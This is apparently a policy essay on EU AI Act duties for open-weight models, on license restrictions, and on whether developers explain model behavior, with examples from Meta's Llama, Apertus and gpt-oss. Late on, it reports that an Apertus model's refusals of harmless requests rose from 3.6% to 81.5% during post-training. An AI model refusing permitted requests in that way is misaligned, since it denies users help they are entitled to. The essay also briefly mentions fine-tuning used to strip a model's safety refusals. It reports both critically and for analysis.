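The Act's drafters reasoned that open release already ensures a high level of transparency. The Commission still requires a summary of the training data because publishing a model doesn't necessarily reveal much about that data. Publication may not reveal much about post-training either, but under the exemption it counts as enough disclosure of post-training.

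To qualify for the exemption, a developer must still publish usage information. The Commission expects this to include, at a minimum, the model's types of input and output, its capabilities and its limitations, so a one-line model card probably wouldn't be enough.

An open-source license does not exempt developers of models with "systemic risk" from any of the four duties above. The Act presumes this risk for models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the Commission can also designate smaller ones. Developers of these models must also evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Chae and colleagues make a related complaint that disclosure laws, including California's act on frontier models (with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations), mainly require safety disclosures for the very largest models, while most of the models people download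 are smaller.

Distillation makes it easier to stay under the threshold, because the Commission lets a developer leave the parent model's training compute out of its total. Meta therefore doesn't have to count the compute used to train Muse Spark toward Muse Glimmer's total, although Muse Glimmer learned by imitating Muse Spark. The rule makes sense for measuring the compute used to train one model, but less sense for finding out where a behavior began.

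A developer whose model crosses the systemic-risk threshold can argue that the model poses no such risk. Before rejecting this argument, the Commission must send a draft decision and hear the developer's reply, and it must give the developer reasons for its decision.

### Which bans an open-source license may contain

The exemption depends on the license, so the Commission had to decide what counts as open source. In the guidelines it lists terms that disqualify a license:

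- limits to research or non-commercial use
- bans on redistribution
- restrictions that begin above a certain number of users
- separate commercial licenses for particular uses

The Mistral Research License fails on the first point, and Llama 4's license fails on the third because of its threshold of 700 million users. Muse Spark Open probably fails on the last, because larger businesses need a separate agreement to sell access to it. The problem in each case is a commercial term, so there is no need to consider the license's list of banned uses.

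The Commission allows a list of banned uses if it consists of "specific, safety-oriented terms" that reasonably restrict uses posing a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. The restrictions must be proportionate to the risk, rest on objective criteria, and not unfairly target particular groups. This is hard to reconcile with an earlier paragraph of the same guidelines, which allows almost no restrictions on use beyond crediting the author and passing on the same terms. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), an article by the law firm Orrick, notes that the Commission hasn't defined which terms qualify.

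A clause against generating child sexual abuse material would pass. DeepSeek's old ban on fully automated decisions that damage people's legal rights is plainly about fundamental rights. The Stable Diffusion ban on medical advice is harder to defend, because a narrower clause would deal with most of the danger. Meta bans fake reviews, which are bad but hard to call a significant risk to public safety.

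A developer that wants the exemption therefore needs a good reason for each ban, though it doesn't have to write the reason down. It would need to give its reasons only if the AI Office challenged its claim to be exempt, and if it lost, it would have to produce the missing documentation but could keep the clause. Even so, this is the nearest European law comes to testing a use restriction on its merits, and a developer that prepared its reasons in advance could easily publish them.

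If a developer clearly excludes the EU market, including products meant for it, the Commission treats the company that brings the model into the EU as the model's provider. A pharmacy supplier in Boston could then take on Meta's duties for Llama 4. Meta's European exclusion probably isn't broad enough to shift those duties, because in its FAQ Meta expressly allows companies outside the EU to sell products built on the model to customers inside it. Meta would remain the provider and have until August 2, 2027 to comply, because Llama 4 came out before August 2, 2025.

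For such older models, the Commission says that a developer who can't recover information about past training data, or would find it disproportionately hard to do so, must publicly disclose and justify this in its copyright policy and its training summary. A reader could learn from this why Meta doesn't know what was in a dataset, but not why its model is cautious about doses.

### When a fine-tuner becomes a provider

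Fine-tuning a model can make the fine-tuner a provider with duties of its own. The Act doesn't specify when, but under the Commission's guidelines, a fine-tuner becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats using more than a third of the original model's training compute for the modification as an indication of such a change.

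Take the start-up that adapted a model on notes from clinics, and suppose the original has 8 billion parameters and learned from 15 trillion tokens of text. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for every token:

$$6 \times (8 \times 10^{9}) \times (1.5 \times 10^{13}) = 7.2 \times 10^{23} \text{ FLOP}$$

A third of that is 2.4 × 10²³. The start-up has 100 million tokens of notes and runs through them three times, which makes 300 million:

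$$6 \times (8 \times 10^{9}) \times (3 \times 10^{8}) = 1.44 \times 10^{19} \text{ FLOP}$$

The start-up would have to do nearly 17,000 times as much training to reach the threshold and become a provider. The number of parameters is the same in both calculations and cancels out, so the test depends on the amount of text. The start-up would need about 5 trillion tokens of clinic notes.

Developers often don't publish their training compute. If the start-up can't find out or estimate the figure, the threshold becomes a third of 10²³ FLOP, or a third of 10²⁵ FLOP if the original model has systemic risk. Even the lower threshold, about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, is more than 2,000 times what the start-up used.

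The Commission concedes that few modifications may meet the test today and calls it forward-looking. The test is a reasonable way to spare small companies from paperwork, but it measures compute, and very little compute can change a model's behavior. Perplexity almost certainly used far less than a third of DeepSeek-R1's training compute to remove its political censorship, and Naseh and colleagues used even less to give a Qwen model R1's answers on Taiwan.

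The guidelines treat the threshold as only an indication, so someone who stripped the refusals about weapons out of a systemic-risk model using little compute might still be said to have changed its systemic risk significantly. The European Commission's *General FAQ* makes that reading harder to support, because it says fine-tuners become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they pass the one-third threshold. Neither document is binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the point.

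A fine-tuner that does qualify has to document only its modification and the data it used. If the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too, and the fine-tuner takes on the heavier duties.

### Below the threshold

Nearly all fine-tuners fall below the threshold, and the guidelines don't settle who is responsible for the models they change. Orrick's reading is that the original developer remains responsible, even though the developer didn't make the change and the fine-tuner has no duty to tell the developer anything. There may be an exception if the fine-tuner markets the model under its own name. Taken literally, that exception would cover many models on Hugging Face, which is hard to reconcile with the Commission's promise that most fine-tuners have no obligations.

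Orrick suggests that developers get the information through contracts that require licensees to report their changes, submit to audits and limit what they modify. This might work for a company that sells licenses to known customers, but an open-weight developer has no list of customers, and an obligation to report every change could disqualify its license from the open-source exemption.

When the original developer is also exempt, companies have no right to documentation from either party. Suppose the start-up fine-tunes an Apache-licensed model without systemic risk and publishes the result. The developer owes companies no documentation of the original model, and the start-up owes them no documentation of its changes. A pharmacy that adopts the new version therefore has no legal right to learn why it has become more cautious, or even that it has.

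### What the company behind the product owes its users

Since August 2, 2026, anyone who makes a system that talks directly to people has had to ensure those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Transparency* gives the example of a chatbot that displays a notice at the start of a conversation. Makers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must also mark the output so that machines can detect that it is AI-generated, though makers of systems already on the market have until December 2, 2026 to do so. The pharmacy's customer therefore learns that a machine refused her question, but these rules don't require anyone to explain the refusal.

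The EU has also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material and those that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. These bans apply from December 2, 2026, according to *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), an article by the law firm William Fry. A system can violate them even if nobody intended that use, provided that such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible without significant technical modification, and the maker lacks adequate safeguards. William Fry thinks a company relying on contract terms alone, such as a license clause, would struggle to show that its safeguards are adequate. The bans require changes to the system's behavior, such as training it to refuse or filtering its output, but they don't require a statement of reasons.

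Article 86 of the Act does create a right to an explanation. Someone significantly affected by a decision can ask the deployer to explain the main elements of the decision and what part a high-risk AI system played in it. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and some insurance pricing. The rules for them don't apply until December 2, 2027, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), so the right will rarely apply before then. A rejected borrower could eventually use it, but the pharmacy's customer probably couldn't, because a shop's refusal to state a dose isn't that kind of decision.

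### California and China

California's AI Transparency Act requires large providers of systems that generate images, video or audio to revoke the license of any licensee that removes the hidden markers from generated content. A 2025 amendment, AB 853, moved the start date from January 1 to August 2, 2026. The Act doesn't cover text, so it wouldn't apply to the pharmacy's assistant.

The revocation rule fits badly with permissive licenses. The copyright license in Apache 2.0 is irrevocable, and the MIT license has no term about markers. A large provider that wants to release an image model openly in California may therefore need a custom license. From January 1, 2027, AB 853 also bars sites that offer model weights for download from knowingly making available a system that doesn't place the required markers.

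China puts its duties on whoever runs a service for the public. Under its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, a provider that finds a user breaking the law with its system must act, for example by warning the user or cutting off access. It must also keep records and report to the authorities. DeepSeek has these duties for its own app. A company that only publishes weights and offers no service to the public in China falls outside the measures, but a business that builds a public app on those weights takes on the duties.

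The measures also require generated content to uphold "core socialist values" and not to undermine national unity. This very likely helps explain R1's stock answers on Taiwan. Anyone can read and criticize the rule, but DeepSeek hasn't had to tell users outside China that it is a reason for those answers.

### Who must disclose what

For a model released in the EU in late 2026, the duties fall as follows.

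| Actor | What it must disclose | Reasons it must give |
|---|---|---|
| Developer without an open-source license | Documentation to regulators on request; use policy, license and data sources to companies that build on the model; training summary to the public | Rationale for key design choices, to regulators only |
| Developer with an open-source license, no systemic risk | Training summary; usage information as a condition of the exemption | None for the model's behavior |
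| Developer of a systemic-risk model, any license | Everything in the first row, plus serious incidents to regulators | Rationale for key design choices, to regulators only |
| Fine-tuner above one third of the original compute | The same kinds of information, for its changes only | At most the rationale for its changes, to regulators |
| Fine-tuner below one third | Usually nothing under the model rules | None |
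| Host that only stores weights | Nothing under the model rules | None |
| Company that builds the product | That users are dealing with an AI; marks on generated content | None for an ordinary chat assistant |

None of the parties in the table has to tell the public why a model refuses a request, why a license bans a use or why a system prompt rules out a subject. Perplexity explained its changes to R1 voluntarily. A fine-tuner that made a model more evasive about medicine could usually publish it without explanation and break none of these rules.

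## Testing the documents against a standard of reasons

The law doesn't require most developers to give reasons, but a license can include them. Many contracts open by stating why the parties are signing, and EU regulations open with numbered recitals that give the reasons for the articles that follow. Recitals aren't binding, but judges use them to interpret the articles. DeepSeek's old license had a similar preamble, though it cited a general concern about misuse that would support almost any ban. Meta could have added a sentence of explanation after each item on its list of prohibited uses for Llama.

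The question of how good that sentence would have to be is similar to one American courts have dealt with in cases about government agencies. Most of their answer comes from two Supreme Court decisions.

### The tests for government agencies

In 1977 the US Department of Transportation ordered carmakers to fit new cars with either airbags or automatic seatbelts. By 1981 the carmakers planned to equip nearly every car with automatic belts that owners could easily detach. The department's road-safety agency decided that the rule would now do little good and dropped it, and insurers sued. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983) the Supreme Court found that the agency had never considered the obvious alternative of requiring airbags alone. A narrower majority also found that the agency had dismissed detachable belts without good evidence, since an automatic belt stays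 in use unless someone detaches it.

Under *State Farm*, an agency must examine the relevant facts and factors, consider the obvious alternatives, and show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". Judges don't ask whether they would have made the same choice.

The other case, *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), concerns when an agency gives its reasons. The managers of a utility company had bought shares in it while the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was reviewing plans to reorganize it, and the SEC refused to let them profit from the purchase. The SEC relied on what it took to be settled court rulings about managers' duties, but the Supreme Court found that those rulings didn't go so far. The SEC's lawyers offered better grounds, which the Court wouldn't consider because the agency hadn't relied on them when it decided. The SEC then reached the same result for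 reasons of its own, and the Court upheld it in 1947.

European law puts less weight on the quality of the reasoning than on whether people can follow it. The EU's treaties require its legal acts to state their reasons clearly enough for those affected to understand them and for a court to review them. In England, the House of Lords held in *South Bucks District Council v Porter* (2004) that where there is a duty to give reasons, they can be brief if they are intelligible and deal with the main points in dispute.

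Much of this standard suits a company. It is fair to expect anyone who makes a rule for thousands of strangers to say which facts led to it and why a milder rule wouldn't be enough. The idea of relevant factors needs adjusting, because Congress tells an agency what to consider, whereas Meta is free to consider its profits and its risk of being sued. It is reasonable to ask Meta to name the factors it actually used.

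No court will send a company's rule back for better reasons, so all that carries over from *Chenery* is the value of publishing a dated reason with the rule. A justification written after a complaint may have nothing to do with why the company made the rule.

### The European exclusion

In the Llama 4 policy, Meta tells people and companies based in the EU that rights to the multimodal models "are not being granted to you". Meta gives no reason in the policy or in its *Troubleshooting & FAQ*.

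Meta did give the press a reason. In July 2024, before any Llama policy contained the exclusion, the company said it would keep its next multimodal model out of the EU because of "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment" (Axios, *Scoop*, 2024). The German news site heise online reported the same statement in *Meta* but found it unclear which EU law was behind it.

According to Axios, Meta's trouble was with data protection law, not the AI Act. Meta wanted to train on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts. It said it had briefed regulators months ahead and sent EU users more than two billion notifications with a way to opt out. In June it had to pause the training, and regulators then sent it dozens of questions.

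That is a reason supported by facts. Meta also answered the most obvious objection, that it still planned to launch in the United Kingdom, which has a nearly identical law. A representative told Axios that EU regulators were taking much longer than others to interpret existing law.

The reason would support keeping the model out of Europe altogether, but the clause still lets the Boston pharmacy offer its assistant to customers in Lyon. That assistant contains the same weights, so it would raise the same concerns about how Meta trained the model, or about how badly a model without European training data would handle local terms and customs. Axios reported that the decision might also stop companies outside the EU from selling such products there, so Meta may have narrowed its plan before writing the clause. The July statement can't explain such a change.

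Meta also doesn't explain why it treats models that handle images differently from text-only models. It promised EU customers a larger text-only Llama at the same time. The difference may be justified, since photographs show people's faces, but Meta didn't make that argument.

*Chenery* raises a further difficulty. Llama 4 came out about nine months after the statement, with the exclusion intact. An agency would have trouble defending a new rule with something a spokesperson once told a reporter about an earlier one, because the facts might have changed. A reasoned version of the clause would have to contain:

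- the law and the unresolved question that led to the exclusion
- why that question affects multimodal models and not text-only ones
- why a company's home address matters if its customers may be in the EU anyway
- which milder options Meta rejected, such as licensing EU companies with a warning about the legal risk
- what would end the exclusion, and when Meta will next review it

Only Meta can supply these reasons. On the third, it might have wanted to keep licensees out of reach of EU regulators, or to put pressure on those regulators. A private company may act for such reasons, and if Meta stated them, readers could judge the exclusion as a bargaining move.

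### The ban on unlicensed practice

The Llama 4 policy also forbids the "unauthorized or unlicensed practice of any profession", with finance, law and medicine as examples. Meta put this under the heading "Violate the law or others' rights", which gives the reason that unlicensed practice is illegal. That reason is nearly enough for this kind of rule. Legislatures created professional licensing and can defend it, so Meta doesn't need to.

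But if the clause only repeats the law, it adds only Meta's power to end the license, and a start-up would want to know when Meta might use it. The clause also doesn't make clear where professional practice begins. Printing a maximum dose in a leaflet isn't practicing medicine, and presumably an assistant that repeats the leaflet isn't either, but it's unclear whether that changes if the assistant takes the customer's age and weight into account. Meta's FAQ works through an example for electric grids but has no entry on professional practice. The clause has the same wording as in Meta's policy for Llama 3.

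Meta's effort to train "unqualified advice" out of Llama 2 comes closer to a reason but reflects a slightly different worry. A licensing rule controls who gives advice, while Meta's training targeted what the model says. A doctor who passes on a wrong answer from Llama hasn't practiced without a license, but a volunteer who passes on a correct one might have. A ban on unlicensed practice is therefore a rough way to prevent bad advice, and under a test like *State Farm*, Meta would have to explain how the ban serves that purpose.

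Meta did choose a fairly mild rule. Klyman found that 8 of 30 developers' policies barred uses such as legal, medical and financial advice, and he points out that such bans also catch the many organizations that give informal advice in these fields. Meta could have taken credit for its choice in a line or two. An invented version of the clause, with reasons, might run:

> You may not use Llama 4 to practice a profession without the license your local law requires. The model makes mistakes that a patient or client may not notice, and licensed professionals have to answer for their mistakes. You may give general information, such as the maximum dose printed on a medicine packet. We decided against banning all professional advice because many people can't easily reach a doctor or a lawyer.

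The draft is short enough to go in the license. Its last sentence is a guess about what Meta thought, and Meta couldn't honestly write that sentence if it never considered the alternative. The draft also lacks evidence about how often the model gets medical questions wrong.

OpenAI has published that kind of evidence for gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models it released under Apache 2.0. In OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger model scores 57.6% on HealthBench, a test built from realistic health conversations, and 30% on its hardest questions. OpenAI adds that open models could be especially useful in global health, where privacy and cost matter, but says these models don't replace a medical professional and aren't intended for diagnosis or treatment. It never explains how the scores and potential benefit led to that limit, or what score would lead it to change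 the limit.

### What a license prevents and what its drafters left out

Some of the gaps in these documents exist because a license is written for the person who accepts it and sets rules for users, not for the model. Even an excellent explanation in the Llama license would reach a pharmacy that uses the model but not the pharmacy's customers. A paragraph on why the model declines to state a dose would not explain any of the license's rules.

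A developer could still attach a statement about the model's behavior to the license as an exhibit, much as the RAIL licenses attach their lists of banned uses. The developer's lawyers would probably object, because a licensee might treat the statement as a promise, and developers supply models "as is" under both Apache 2.0 and the Llama license.

Lawyers have another motive for leaving reasons out. If Meta wrote that it bans Llama from running electric grids because the model makes errors, the company in Burlington could argue that the ban doesn't cover a system in which an engineer checks every command. A stated purpose narrows a rule and gives the people bound by it grounds to challenge how it applies. That is inconvenient for Meta, but it is much of what makes a reason valuable to everyone else.

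All of this favors a separate document. It could address the public, describe the model without promising anything, and change as the developer learns more, whereas the terms attached to downloaded weights don't change after the download. Nothing in Apache 2.0, MIT or the Llama license prevents a developer from publishing one. Meta already interprets its license terms on a separate page, and could just as easily have justified them there.

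The omissions go beyond open weights. Klyman cites a 2023 review in which only two of ten leading developers gave users any justification when enforcing their use policies, even though a company that suspends an account knows which user to notify and which rule it applied.

### Apertus and its charter

A group of Swiss institutions led by ETH Zurich, EPFL and the national supercomputing center has published such a document, the Swiss AI Charter, which lists principles for the group's Apertus models. The group released the models under Apache 2.0 in September 2025, along with the charter and the training data and code. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025) includes the charter's full text, which has 11 articles and runs to a little over two pages.

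Article 6 covers the same subject as Meta's ban on unlicensed practice, but as a rule for the model. Apertus must not present itself as a licensed professional or give licensed advice. It should offer background knowledge, avoid advising on specific cases, and refer people to a professional when they need one. A pharmacy customer could apply this rule herself. The maximum dose on the packet is background knowledge, so Apertus should tell her. Whether she can safely take that much with her other medicines is a question about her specific case, so it should refer her to the pharmacist.

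The charter describes behavior in far more detail than anything Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek or Qwen publishes, but it contains few reasons. The preamble refers to Switzerland's constitutional values, its democratic traditions and human dignity. The rest is mostly instructions without reasons, and Article 6 doesn't explain why it draws the line between general information and a specific case.

The researchers offer a survey instead of an argument. They asked 163 Swiss residents how far chatbots should follow each article. Leaving out neutral answers, 97.3% agreed on average, and Article 6 had the lowest agreement, at 92.6%. This is more consultation than most developers report, but respondents judged each article as a whole, so someone who liked referrals to professionals and disliked the limit on specific advice could give only one answer. The result shows that people accept the rules, but it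 doesn't explain why the rules are right. The survey also left out people living outside Switzerland, such as a user in Cambodia.

The method used to train Apertus on the charter has a weakness. For controversial subjects, the researchers gave the charter to one of Alibaba's Qwen models, had it score possible answers from 1 to 9, and trained Apertus on the scores. They therefore relied on a Chinese company's model to apply the Swiss principles. They also instructed the Qwen model "Don't think or explain", so it left no reasoning to check.

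The team changed this in the next version. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki et al., 2026) describes a final training stage in which a newer Qwen model reads each answer alongside the charter and writes feedback on how to follow the charter more closely. Apertus then learns to answer more as it would if it could see that feedback. The team also tried having Apertus criticize its own answers. That made it follow the charter better, with a win rate of 73.2% against 67.4% with the Qwen judge, but lowered its mathematics performance by roughly 3%, so they kept the Qwen judge.

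That explanation would do well under *State Farm*, because the team names the alternative, reports the measurements and connects them to the choice. It also gives critics a specific objection, that a project that advertises its values gave up some adherence to them for better results in mathematics.

Only the smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, went through this stage. The team left it out of the 70-billion-parameter version because it seemed to damage the model's mathematics, then found after the release that the real cause was a mismatch between the configurations of two training runs. They published both the original reason and the correction. A developer that follows *Chenery* in spirit would do the same, because the mistaken reason is still why the released model skipped the stage.

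Even so, the charter doesn't explain everything Apertus does. One benchmark measures how often a model refuses harmless requests that look harmful. On its hardest questions, the smaller model refused 3.6% after its first stage of post-training and 81.5% by the end. Xu and colleagues caution that a model may reasonably refuse some of these questions, so the figures show a trend, not an error rate. They still list excessive caution as a limitation, and it is hard to reconcile with Article 8, which tells the model to avoid paternalism. If Apertus refused to state the dose on the packet, the customer could read Article 6 and conclude that the refusal was deliberate, but it might be a side effect that the developers are trying to remove.

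### Whether the Model Spec covers gpt-oss

OpenAI's Model Spec is much longer than the Swiss charter, and OpenAI gives reasons for it. According to *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the document opens with three goals: empowering developers and users, preventing serious harm, and keeping the company's "license to operate". It then explains how OpenAI balances them. The third goal is unusually candid, since a user who thinks ChatGPT is protecting OpenAI more than her can find that motive in the document.

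It is much less clear that any of this applies to OpenAI's open-weight models. OpenAI introduced the 2025 version of the Spec as an outline of intended behavior for the models that power its own products, and a hospital that runs gpt-oss on its own servers isn't using one of those products. When OpenAI introduced gpt-oss and described its training, it said that the models follow its "safety policies" by default and didn't mention the Spec. That is a narrower commitment, since the Spec also covers matters such as tone and how to treat contested opinions.

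The two probably overlap a lot. OpenAI trained gpt-oss with methods similar to those it used for o3, and says the model's personality is like that of the models in ChatGPT. A deployer might therefore use the Spec to guess why gpt-oss answered as it did, but could not be sure.

One difference would remain even if OpenAI declared that the Spec applied. The Spec ranks OpenAI's rules above the deployer's, and the deployer's above the user's. OpenAI also trained gpt-oss to prioritize the system message, then the developer's message, then the user's. But whoever runs a downloaded copy writes the system message. OpenAI can justify having the highest authority by its own goals, but on a downloaded copy that authority belongs to someone with other goals, who would have to give other reasons for it.

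OpenAI explains its decision to release the weights much more fully. Because attackers could fine-tune gpt-oss and OpenAI couldn't take it back, the company itself fine-tuned the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology, chemistry and cyberattacks. Its safety advisers concluded that even this version stayed below the level OpenAI classes as "High" capability. OpenAI also found that at least one existing open model already came close on most of its biology tests. A critic can dispute the threshold or the tests, but these findings are reasons for releasing the model. They don't explain why the model refused a particular user's request.

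### What happens to the reasons after fine-tuning

A charter describes the model its writers trained. If the start-up with the pain app fine-tunes Apertus on clinic notes, Article 6 will still be online, but nobody will know whether the new model follows it. The published reasons will still accurately describe what the original developers wanted and explain any behavior that survives fine-tuning.

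The Apertus team makes it easier to find out what survives. It released the model as it stood after each stage of post-training, so the start-up could put its ibuprofen question to each version and see where the refusal first appears. It also published its tests, including one that scores how well a model follows the charter, and the start-up could run that test on its own version. OpenAI released only the finished gpt-oss models, so a deployer can't trace a refusal back through their training.

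Xu and colleagues write that a deployer who disagrees with a principle "can see what to change, and retrain". The charter stage for the smaller model took only two hours on 128 processors, so the start-up could rewrite Article 6 and repeat the stage in 256 processor-hours. But this might change the model less than the start-up wants. The team deliberately kept that stage light, and the preference training before it had already raised the model's charter score by 22.5 points. Most of the caution also dates from that earlier training, so repeating only the last stage would probably leave much of it in place.

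Whoever changes a model should also say which of the old reasons still apply. Apache 2.0, which covers both Apertus and gpt-oss, requires people who redistribute modified files to state that they changed them, but not what they changed or why. A useful note could be two sentences long: "We replaced Article 6 because a pharmacist reads every answer before it goes out. We haven't retested the other articles." The second sentence matters because fine-tuning can change behavior unintentionally, as it did with the sports-team models.
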